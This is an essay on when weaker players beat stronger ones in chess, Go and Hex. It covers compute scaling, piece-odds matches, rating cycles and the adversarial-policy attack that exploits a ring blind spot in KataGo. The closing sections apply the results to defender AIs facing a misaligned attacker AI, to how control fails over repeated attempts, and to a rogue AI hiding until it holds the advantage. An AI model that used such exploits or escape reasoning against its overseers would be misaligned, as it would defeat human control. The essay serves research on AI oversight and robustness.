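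Suppose the komi is 7.5, the fair value is 7, and a perfect player meets an engine that makes a losing mistake in one of every ten games it plays as White. The engine loses only those games as White, but it loses every game as Black because it starts from a lost position. Its skill is the same with both colors. If it plays each color equally often, it loses 55% of its games overall, which is a gap of only 35 Elo points.

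## What extra computing or extra pieces buy the weaker side

A handicap lets a weaker Go player compete with a stronger one by changing the starting position. Extra computing can do the same for a program without changing the starting position. The clearest measurements come from games small enough for programs to play perfectly.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and each learned only from games against itself, as AlphaZero did. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and had each play 1,024 games against every other version for the same board size, half with each colour. The best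 versions also scored about evenly against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

Among the best versions at each level of training computing, ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points on every board. At that rate, a player with twice as much computing as its opponent would win about 70% of the games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds.

In a very simple contest, a player with twice the computing wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of computing, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex players might similarly have a pool of strategies that grows with their computing, but says the evidence so far can't rule out a coincidence.

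Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and with Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate quarters of the board. They write the expected score of player A against player B as

E = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α)

where C_A and C_B are the amounts of training computing, and α is the rating gain from ten times the computing, divided by 400. Both games gave an α of 0.55. Jones's Hex data imply about 1.3, and the two-thirds rule is the case where α is 1.

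| Source of α | α | Score with twice the opponent's computing | Score with a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex results | 1.3 | 71% | 5% |
| Two-thirds rule | 1 | 67% | 9% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 22% |

A player with a tenth of its opponent's computing would therefore score about four times as much in Connect Four as in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The difference could come from the games themselves, or from Jones making the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

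*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that regularities like these let developers predict how much computing they need for a given strength. This works only up to a limit. In all three games, more computing stopped helping once the programs reached perfect or nearly perfect play. Larger games need more computing to reach that limit, since each step up in Hex board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

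More computing during training can also make up for less computing during play. On the nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search per game to play equally well. A side that couldn't do the extra training could search longer instead, but it would have to do so in every game.

### Giving a chess engine more time

The Stockfish developers' page *Useful data* describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of the engine. One had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other had eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. That is a gap of 218 Elo points, or 73 for each doubling of time, which is close to the 66 that Neumann and Gros's α of 0.55 implies. The copy with less time avoided defeat in 44% of the games, almost always by drawing.

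Eight processors are worth somewhat less than eight times as long on one processor. In a similar match, they gained 179 points.

Each doubling of thinking time gains an engine fewer points as the games get longer. Rebel's *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports matches between copies of Stockfish 9 in which one copy had twice as much time. That copy was 109 points stronger when the other had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 66 points stronger when it had two minutes, and 45 points stronger when it had 20 minutes, though the last figure comes from only 100 games. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* shows the same decline for the engine Komodo, which gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points from eight successive doublings, starting from very fast games.

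#### How much of the decline is only draws?

Longer games are also more often drawn, and draws hide part of any gap. If draws were the whole explanation, extra time would still help as much as before, but the ratings wouldn't show it. To check this, the table below compares plain Elo with measures that draws affect less. For the engine Gaviota, in the test described earlier, and for Stockfish 9, we leave draws out. For Stockfish 14, in its matches against Stockfish 17 from balanced openings, we use the pair measure. The last row, from *Useful data*, uses normalized Elo to show what Stockfish gains by looking one half-move further ahead, which takes a little less than twice as much work at these depths.

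| Extra computing | Range of conditions | Fall in plain Elo gain | Fall on the other measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaviota, twice the positions | from 2,000 positions per move to 128,000 | 36% | 8% |
| Stockfish 9, twice the time | from 15 seconds for 40 moves to 2 minutes | 39% | 31% |
| Stockfish 14, four times the time | from 10 seconds per game to 60 | 46% | 21% |
| Stockfish, one half-move deeper | from 7 half-moves to 17 | 73% | 60% |

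Draws explain most of the decline in the gain from extra computing for Gaviota, about half of it for Stockfish 14, and roughly a fifth in the other two cases. These shares are rough because the three corrected measures differ. But the gain fell on every measure, so extra computing does help less when a player already has a lot of it, though plain Elo exaggerates the drop.

It's less clear whether the gain from extra time shrinks as engines improve. When Stockfish's developers gave 20% more time to 17 versions of the engine, from 5 to 17.1, each gained between 28 and 39 points, with no clear trend. In their five-second tournament, the same increase added about 38 points to version 7 but only about 25 to version 15.

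Forecasts of where the gains from doubling will end have been unreliable. One forum member fitted a curve to the Komodo results and projected that all further doublings together would add less than 100 points. Laskos had expected doubling to stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3700 to 3800. In 2020 he withdrew his general claims about such limits, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

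### What a year of development is worth

A side can also be at a disadvantage because its development lags, and Stockfish's history lets us measure that disadvantage in rating points. In the five-second tournament, version 15 (April 2022) finished 555 to 661 points above version 7 (January 2016), depending on the openings, or roughly 90 to 105 points a year. The Stockfish developers gave a lower figure when they released version 14 in 2021, about 80 points a year over the previous five years.

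The gains are smaller in longer games. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates most versions at three time limits.

| Versions | Time between releases | Gain in short games | Gain in long games | Gain in very long games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 18 | 8 years, to January 2026 | 470 | 338 | 268 |
| 11 to 12 | 7 months, to September 2020 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 17 to 17.1 | 7 months, to March 2025 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

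Over the eight years, each year of development added an average of 59 points in short games and 34 in very long ones. But progress was uneven. An engine seven months behind version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, trailed it by at least 90 points, while one seven months behind version 17.1 trailed by at most 10. We therefore can't infer much about a lag in strength from a lag in months unless we also know what the leader's developers discovered in that time.

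Extra computing can make up for older software, but Stockfish 14 needed roughly 6 to 16 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17, which was released about three years later.

Developers with access to a rival engine's evaluations can also train their own engine on them, so it doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. The Leela team supplied billions of evaluated positions for training Stockfish 14's network. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions.

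### An amateur against Stockfish without its queen

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* tests how far extra pieces can make up for a lack of skill. An amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish 14 on Lichess after removing some of the engine's pieces. The engine played at the site's strongest setting, which allows about one second per move.

| Stockfish plays without | Games | Result for the amateur |
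| --- | --- | --- |
| A queen | 10 | lost only 1, a win rate of about 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 described | won 2, lost 2 |
| A rook | about 50 | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 50, a win rate of about 2% |
| A knight | "a few" | lost all |

The amateur tried to play safely and exchange pieces at every opportunity. In the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. With an extra queen, the amateur started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

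By the same count, an extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but the amateur did far worse with it. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game. Until then, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish with equal pieces, and by the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had won back most of the lead.

The results with a queen and with a rook are clear enough, but four games with two bishops are too few to show much, because two wins out of four are compatible, at the 95% level, with any win rate from about 7% to 93%.

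Some readers doubted that the lesson applies to a rogue AI, because such an AI would hide until it no longer had a disadvantage. One pointed out that human players reliably beat the computer opponents in strategy games even when the computer gets far more resources.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, objected that Stockfish's developers had no reason to prepare it for starting without a queen, because it would never lose one in the opening of a normal game. The amateur could play ordinary chess, so Branwen argued that the handicap was larger than the missing piece. Another reader doubted this because Stockfish has to evaluate many bad lines sensibly while it calculates. According to the release notes for Stockfish 14, its new network handles large differences in material better, which partly supports the second reader.

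But an engine can evaluate a bad position correctly and still miss the best chance of winning it. An engine that assumes perfect replies gives a move no credit for being hard to answer, so it will choose one that loses slightly more slowly instead. Against a human, the move that is harder to answer is usually better.

### Engines built to play with fewer pieces

The Leela project has built engines for odds games. It began with a strong ordinary network and a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela play for winning chances against a weaker opponent instead of assuming the best defence. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, explains that in odds games playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances, for example by giving up another pawn or two. Lichess notes that Leela also retreats from exchanges even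 when this objectively harms its position, which works directly against the amateur's method of exchanging pieces.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the team next trained networks for the handicap, using knight-odds games between the earlier version of Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players. In an unofficial match with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, the new version started a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best previous record at this handicap was Komodo Dragon's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

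Two matches from 2024 give an idea of how much the training helped, because the human players had almost the same rating and both had an extra knight. In March, David Navara beat the older version by 7 points to 3. In December, Awonder Liang lost to the specialised version by 9.5 to 4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also gives the results for the games with three minutes plus two seconds per move, in which Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10. The samples are small, and the two players differ in style.

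The best players in the world did no better in blitz. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second, lost 8.5 to 0.5 over nine games despite having an extra knight, as Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). He then lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, even though he also moved first in eight of the fourteen games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of that match and of an earlier one, which Nakamura drew with an extra queen but very little time.

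#### The clock

Human players do much better when they have longer to think. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the player who starts with more pieces much more than it helps the opponent. Anyone who can win slow games with an extra knight will therefore have some "fair time control", a time limit at which the match is even.

Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, played eight games against Leela in January 2025. He had an extra knight and an hour plus 30 seconds per move. He won 2, lost 1 and drew 5. Leela moved almost instantly, searching 20,000 positions per move on the first day and 30,000 after that. Benjamin's rating was about 350 points below Nakamura's, so the time limit must have mattered a great deal.

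A larger test in November 2025 offered prize money to encourage serious play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the human players had an extra rook and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela still moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166.

| Leela without a rook | Average opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's performance rating |
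| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blitz, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating that would fit a set of results. The two figures differ by almost 600 points, although the handicap was the same. Kaufman puts the normal difference in quality between these two time limits at about 500 points, so the time limit seems to matter slightly more with odds than without. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably underrated.

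Everyone in Jerusalem who won with an extra rook scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players scored above 90% and still lost. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by the human made the game close. The five human winners simplified into endings where the extra material decided the game.

From these games, the report estimates that at this time limit a player needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. It also revises the values of the missing pieces at the start of the game to 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, with one particular pawn counting as 1. On this scale two bishops are worth about 7 and a rook only 4, which fits the amateur's results much better than the usual values do.

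#### Queen for knight

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. With three minutes per game, Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. Kaufman then added a second per move, and strong players played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best player, Felix Xie, scored 25 out of 57.

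Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the human player had to avoid mistakes throughout a long game with very little time on the clock. Leela often closed the position, leaving no obvious way to use the extra material without giving some of it back.

Draws were much easier to get than wins. Participants said Leela would generally allow a draw by repetition if it was still far behind. A draw didn't win the prize, but the same handicap would have been much more useful to a player who only needed to avoid losing.

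### What the same knight is worth to different players

Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near master level, and much less to weaker players. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes his examples of the ratings at which an extra knight makes a match even in reasonably quick games.

| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
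| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

He puts the value at perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. Weak players often give away a piece or more by mistake, so an extra knight at the start may not last long. The amateur remembered losing many games this way as a child, against a much stronger parent who played without a queen.

The amateur's own success seems to contradict this. By the Elo formula, going from one win in 1.3 million games to a 90% win rate takes about 2,800 points, far more than you would expect from Kaufman's figures for a player rated 1100, even with an extra queen instead of a knight. But the one-in-1.3-million figure was never reliable, and ordinary Stockfish did little to exploit the amateur's weaknesses. Against the specialised Leela, a player needs to be close to international master level, one title below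 grandmaster, just to break even in blitz with an extra queen. The value of extra pieces therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the player who has them.

Gwern suggested a cleaner test in which engines play both sides, which would also show how much extra thinking time makes up for a missing piece. No direct comparison is available for today's engines, but the Komodo results give a rough idea. Doubling Komodo's thinking time eight times, to 256 times the original, gained it 766 rating points in total, less than the 1,000 that Kaufman says a knight is worth near master level.

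Rebel did have engines play both sides, but it didn't vary the time. Stockfish 11 started without a knight and played 200 games against each of 30 engines, including a copy of itself with all its pieces. It broke even against opponents rated around 2700 and lost all 200 games to the copy.

Gwern also argued that as players get closer to perfection, the handicap that makes a match even must shrink towards zero. A perfect player can't improve, so a player who is nearly as good needs only a tiny advantage to make the match even. This fits Kaufman's estimates. If a knight is worth more rating points as players improve, then a smaller fraction of a knight is enough to offset a given rating gap. The two-stone match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo also fits the argument, since two stones seem to have made up for what would normally be a very large Elo gap.

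In chess, a small advantage may not be enough to win, because the other side can still draw. When both sides play almost perfectly, a head start decides the game if it is too large for the other side to hold a draw, and otherwise makes no difference. Top engines are already close to this point, since an opening advantage far smaller than a knight is often enough to win.

The value of a head start depends on how well the weaker side can use it. When each played Stockfish 11 with an extra knight, Komodo 14 scored 198.5 points out of 200, Crafty scored 119.5, and Fruit 2.1 scored 66.

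## When a lower-rated player beats a higher-rated one

A weaker player can sometimes win without extra time or pieces by exploiting a flaw in a particular opponent. Ratings can't show this kind of advantage. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent every time and loses to the other every time, so all three score 50% and get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict an even match between any two of them, but the result of every game is certain.

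A lower-rated player can beat a higher-rated one when results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that distinct skill levels are meaningless in a purely cyclic game like this, but that real games tend to mix cycles with ordinary differences in skill.

*CHSM8* (2026) rates a group of chess-playing neural networks by their scores against a single opponent, a version of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 2000. One version of CHSM8 was rated 1890 and a rival called Otter was rated 2021, so CHSM8 should have scored about 32% against Otter, but it scored 56%. The weakened Stockfish therefore beats CHSM8, CHSM8 beats Otter, and Otter narrowly beats the weakened Stockfish. The weakened Stockfish plays strong moves with deliberate mistakes mixed in, and Otter is presumably better at punishing those mistakes than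 at beating other networks.

Cycles may be more common in other games. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had language models play each other at five board games and found many cycles in all of them except chess. Some cycles included nearly every model.

### What one number leaves out

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, extended the Elo system to handle cycles. In the simplest version, each player has a rating R and two further numbers, a and b, and the formula uses an adjusted gap:

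gap = R_A − R_B + (a_A × b_B − b_A × a_B)

In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves have equal ratings. Let (a, b) be (1, 0) for rock, (−0.5, 0.87) for scissors and (−0.5, −0.87) for paper. The term in brackets is +0.87 for rock against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock. If one unit is worth 1,000 rating points, the formula gives the winning move a 99% chance in each matchup.

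A single rating can put players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A is the only player favored against both of the others. But if each pair plays equally often, A averages 51% and B averages 74%, so Elo ranks B first. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo fails on some simple games without cycles because it assumes that skill gaps add up.

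### The attack on KataGo

Unlike the players in these examples, the Go program KataGo is superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The attackers had a copy of KataGo that stayed the same throughout. They could see which moves its network favoured in any position, but the attack didn't use the network's internal workings. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against KataGo, and only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

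The adversary started out playing at random, so it would have lost every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to a harder one each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. In the last stages they made KataGo harder to beat by letting it search more, from 1 visit per move up to 131,072. (A visit is one step of the search, which usually examines one new position.)

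The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Once Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost every game. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

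Training the second adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it plays far above the level of the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

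Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% score puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on a Go server, its rank after more than 2,300 games was about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, who was new to Go, also beat it. The European formula gives a 17 kyu player roughly one chance in 30 billion against a player rated 3209, the rough estimate for KataGo derived earlier. The formula is unreliable at such a large gap, but no sensible correction would raise that chance to 97%.

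#### The encircled group

The adversary first places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds and treats as dead. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

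KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety by a local method that fails when the group forms a ring. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them through self-play. Searching further helps but doesn't eliminate the error. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

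People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed a two-stone handicap in his favour to beat a later KataGo in 2026. According to 羊城晚报's report on that match, when an AI ignores a group that isn't yet safe, human opponents are almost certain that it has a good reply ready. That assumption may help explain why nobody seems to have exploited this flaw in the first three years after KataGo's release.

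Adversaries that beat the strongest KataGo network did badly against a much earlier, weaker one. The researchers looked at games from partway through the adversary's training and concluded that the early network probably didn't recognise the trap either. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to its training compute, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move.

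Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was more of this training, which later KataGo networks had received. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining small patches, with a transformer, in case the patches were causing the problem.

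| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table capture a ring, though the rings differ in size and shape. These differences hardly matter to a person, but KataGo didn't reliably apply what it had learned about one ring to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

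The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but a later version, after much more training, won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% at 65,536 visits and needed 26% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat.

Learning to stop a known attack took KataGo far less computing than finding one took the attacker, by a factor of 18. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it. In their experiments, though, the defending program stopped changing, and the adversary could then train against it for as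 long as necessary.

The May 2024 network was the newest they attacked, and KataGo has had more than two years of training since, so these tests don't measure how often a new adversary would beat today's version. KataGo's recent support for transformers is no reason to assume the flaw is gone, since the transformer in the table had it too.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw. His description matches the ring attack, but he was recounting other people's discoveries and reported no new test.

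### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common among middling players and rare among the best. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

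"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof treats moves as a code. Each player in a huge set has its own number, which it spells out with stones on its own half of the board while reading its opponent's. Both then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle that runs through every player. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 players. All of them are terrible at Go, but they are still better than players who always try to lose, so they belong in the middle of the skill range, where cycles are longest.

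A cycle of wins is impossible at the very top because nobody beats a perfect player over a pair of games with colours swapped. The evidence for the region just below comes from experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs per game, varying how far each one searched and how it made random choices, and compared their results. The spinning-top shape appeared in games such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board.

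Wang and colleagues think their attack conflicts with this account, because KataGo is far stronger than any human and yet is part of a cycle, losing to an adversary that an ordinary amateur can beat. Whether it does conflict depends on how strength is measured. KataGo is near the top by its average results, but the 2022 version was far from the top by the score it could guarantee against any opponent, since at least one opponent held it to less than 3%. The shape could therefore be right, with KataGo lower down than its rating suggests.

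The experiments also had little chance of finding such a cycle, because they sampled programs that played generally well or badly, not programs trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues knew that training can produce weak strategies that beat strong ones. They mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and programs that DeepMind trained to find weaknesses in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player. They also suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for AI systems than for people. So the spinning top may describe games correctly, but it doesn't justify assuming that a superhuman program is high enough up to be safe from much weaker opponents.

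### Draws that Stockfish takes for wins

Chess engines also misjudge positions that people find easy, but with less serious results. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example, called a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but can't break through, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that nothing will happen, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close to the 50-move limit, and Leela does no better.

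Stockfish still beats every human. A commenter on the post explains that fortresses are rare, and that detecting them hasn't added enough strength in Fishtest's self-play games to justify the added complexity. KataGo's blind spot lasted for a similar reason. Self-play favors whatever wins most often against copies of the same program, and a flaw that neither side exploits doesn't affect the results.

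A fortress usually holds Stockfish to a draw in a game it had evaluated as winning, whereas a ring makes KataGo lose a game it was winning easily. A draw is still enough for a defender who doesn't need to win, and an engine that mistakes a fortress for a winning position may steer straight into one. The main difficulty for the defender is surviving long enough to build the fortress.

### Who gets to study whom

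A large rating gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the stronger side wins if the weaker side can study its opponent first. Wang and colleagues' adversary relied on an unchanging copy of its opponent, unlimited practice games, and a clear result after each one. It did much worse against two other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those rates are remarkable for a novice, and human experts did far better once they understood its strategy.

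The stronger side can use the same method, often with more computing power. This weakens the case for relying on draws. Stockfish draws almost every game against other top engines, but nobody trained those engines to beat one fixed version of Stockfish. Regan's estimate of a rating ceiling assumes that the best chess engines would score at least 25% against an opponent trained that way. In Go, KataGo with 4,096 visits scored less than 3% against such an opponent.

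Chess engines may hold up better, because they can often still draw after a single misjudgement. Evidence from a card game suggests that ordinary results are a poor guide to how well a program resists opponents trained specifically to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched when they played each other. Against such opponents, their results were 28 points apart, although the researchers trained only one opponent for each program.

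More training can make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training new opponents to exploit it at successive stages of its development. The more Solly had played against itself, the less success these opponents had. The test used a small three-player version of the game, however, and KataGo had also played tens of millions of games against itself before anyone found the ring.

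## What the games imply for contests between AI systems

The hopeful argument from chess has two premises. The first is that near the top of chess, a weaker engine rarely loses to a stronger one. The second is that a defending AI doesn't have to beat a misaligned one, because people stay safe as long as the defender doesn't lose. If both are true, a defender could be much weaker than the attacker and still keep people safe.

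People who make this argument also assume, usually without saying so, that a real contest would be like one chess game from the normal starting position. Such a game starts level and can end in a draw, with no replay required.

### How rarely the weaker engine loses

Most of the evidence that engines nearly always draw comes from opponents of similar strength, such as the finalists in correspondence chess. A match between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 is closer to the case of a lagging defender, because about three years of development separate them. The older engine lost 37.6% of the game pairs and at least 20% of the individual games when they played from balanced openings with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

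More thinking time for both sides helps the weaker engine. With a sixth of the time, Stockfish 14 lost 53% of the pairs, so the longer limit cut its losses by about 30%. If every further sixfold increase had the same effect, Stockfish 14 would still lose about 13% of the pairs in games with more than three hours per player. This estimate is based on only two time limits, and the real figure could be much lower.

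The claim that a weaker engine rarely loses is therefore well supported for small gaps. For a three-year gap, it is false in fast games, and there is little evidence from slow games.

### Surviving more than once

An AI attacker that fails might simply try again. If the results of the pairs are independent, Stockfish 14's chance of getting through ten of them without losing one is

(1 − 0.376)^10 ≈ 0.9%

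Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a general formula for this kind of situation. Their subject is the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. Suppose that each attempt to keep control fails with probability p, that the attempts come at regular intervals τ, and that a single failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after time t is then

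P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and that chance falls to one half after a time of

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

The next table applies these formulas to chess results. The second row comes from the match in which Stockfish 14 had eight times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17. The third is the Rao-Kupper example with an underlying gap of 200 points and a drawing margin of 800.

| Weaker side | Loses one contest | Contests until survival falls to 50% | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
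| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 14, equal time (pairs) | 37.6% | 1.5 | 0.9% | almost never |
| Stockfish 14, eight times as much time (pairs) | 6.1% | 11 | 54% | 0.2% |
| Rao-Kupper example (games) | 3.1% | 22 | 73% | 4% |
| A much safer defender | 0.1% | 693 | 99% | 90% |

With eight times as much thinking time, Stockfish 14 was only 7 rating points behind, but it would still lose at least one of ten pairs almost half the time. Being exactly equal wouldn't have helped much. If the two engines had split the decisive pairs evenly, Stockfish 14 would have lost 4% of all pairs, and at least one of ten about a third of the time.

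The value of a draw to a defender depends on what happens next. With equal time, Stockfish 14 tied or won 62% of the pairs, nearly all of them ties. If one tie were enough to end the conflict, it would survive about 62% of the time. But if the engines replayed every tied pair until one of them won, Stockfish 14 would win only about 1% of the time, because it won 131 of the 13,606 decisive pairs. A failed attack by an AI might expose the attacker and let people shut it down, which would make a draw nearly as good as a win, but it might also leave the attacker unharmed and better informed.

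The risk from repeated contests also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose a defender has a 37.6% chance of having a flaw that loses every contest, and otherwise never loses. It then has a 62.4% chance of surviving ten contests, or a thousand. The first contest shows whether the defender has the flaw, and repetition adds no danger. An attacker that learns from its failures makes repetition more dangerous than the formula suggests. Wang and colleagues' adversary, for example, went from losing every game against KataGo to winning 97% of them. A defender that learns between contests can reduce the risk.

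The formula also shows why speed matters. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that chess players take turns, so a fast AI has to wait for its opponent, whereas in real life it could make 1,000 moves for each of its opponent's. If greater speed lets an attacker try ten times as often, the defender has to cut the risk per attempt to roughly a tenth to stay safe for the same length of time.

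### Who chooses the field

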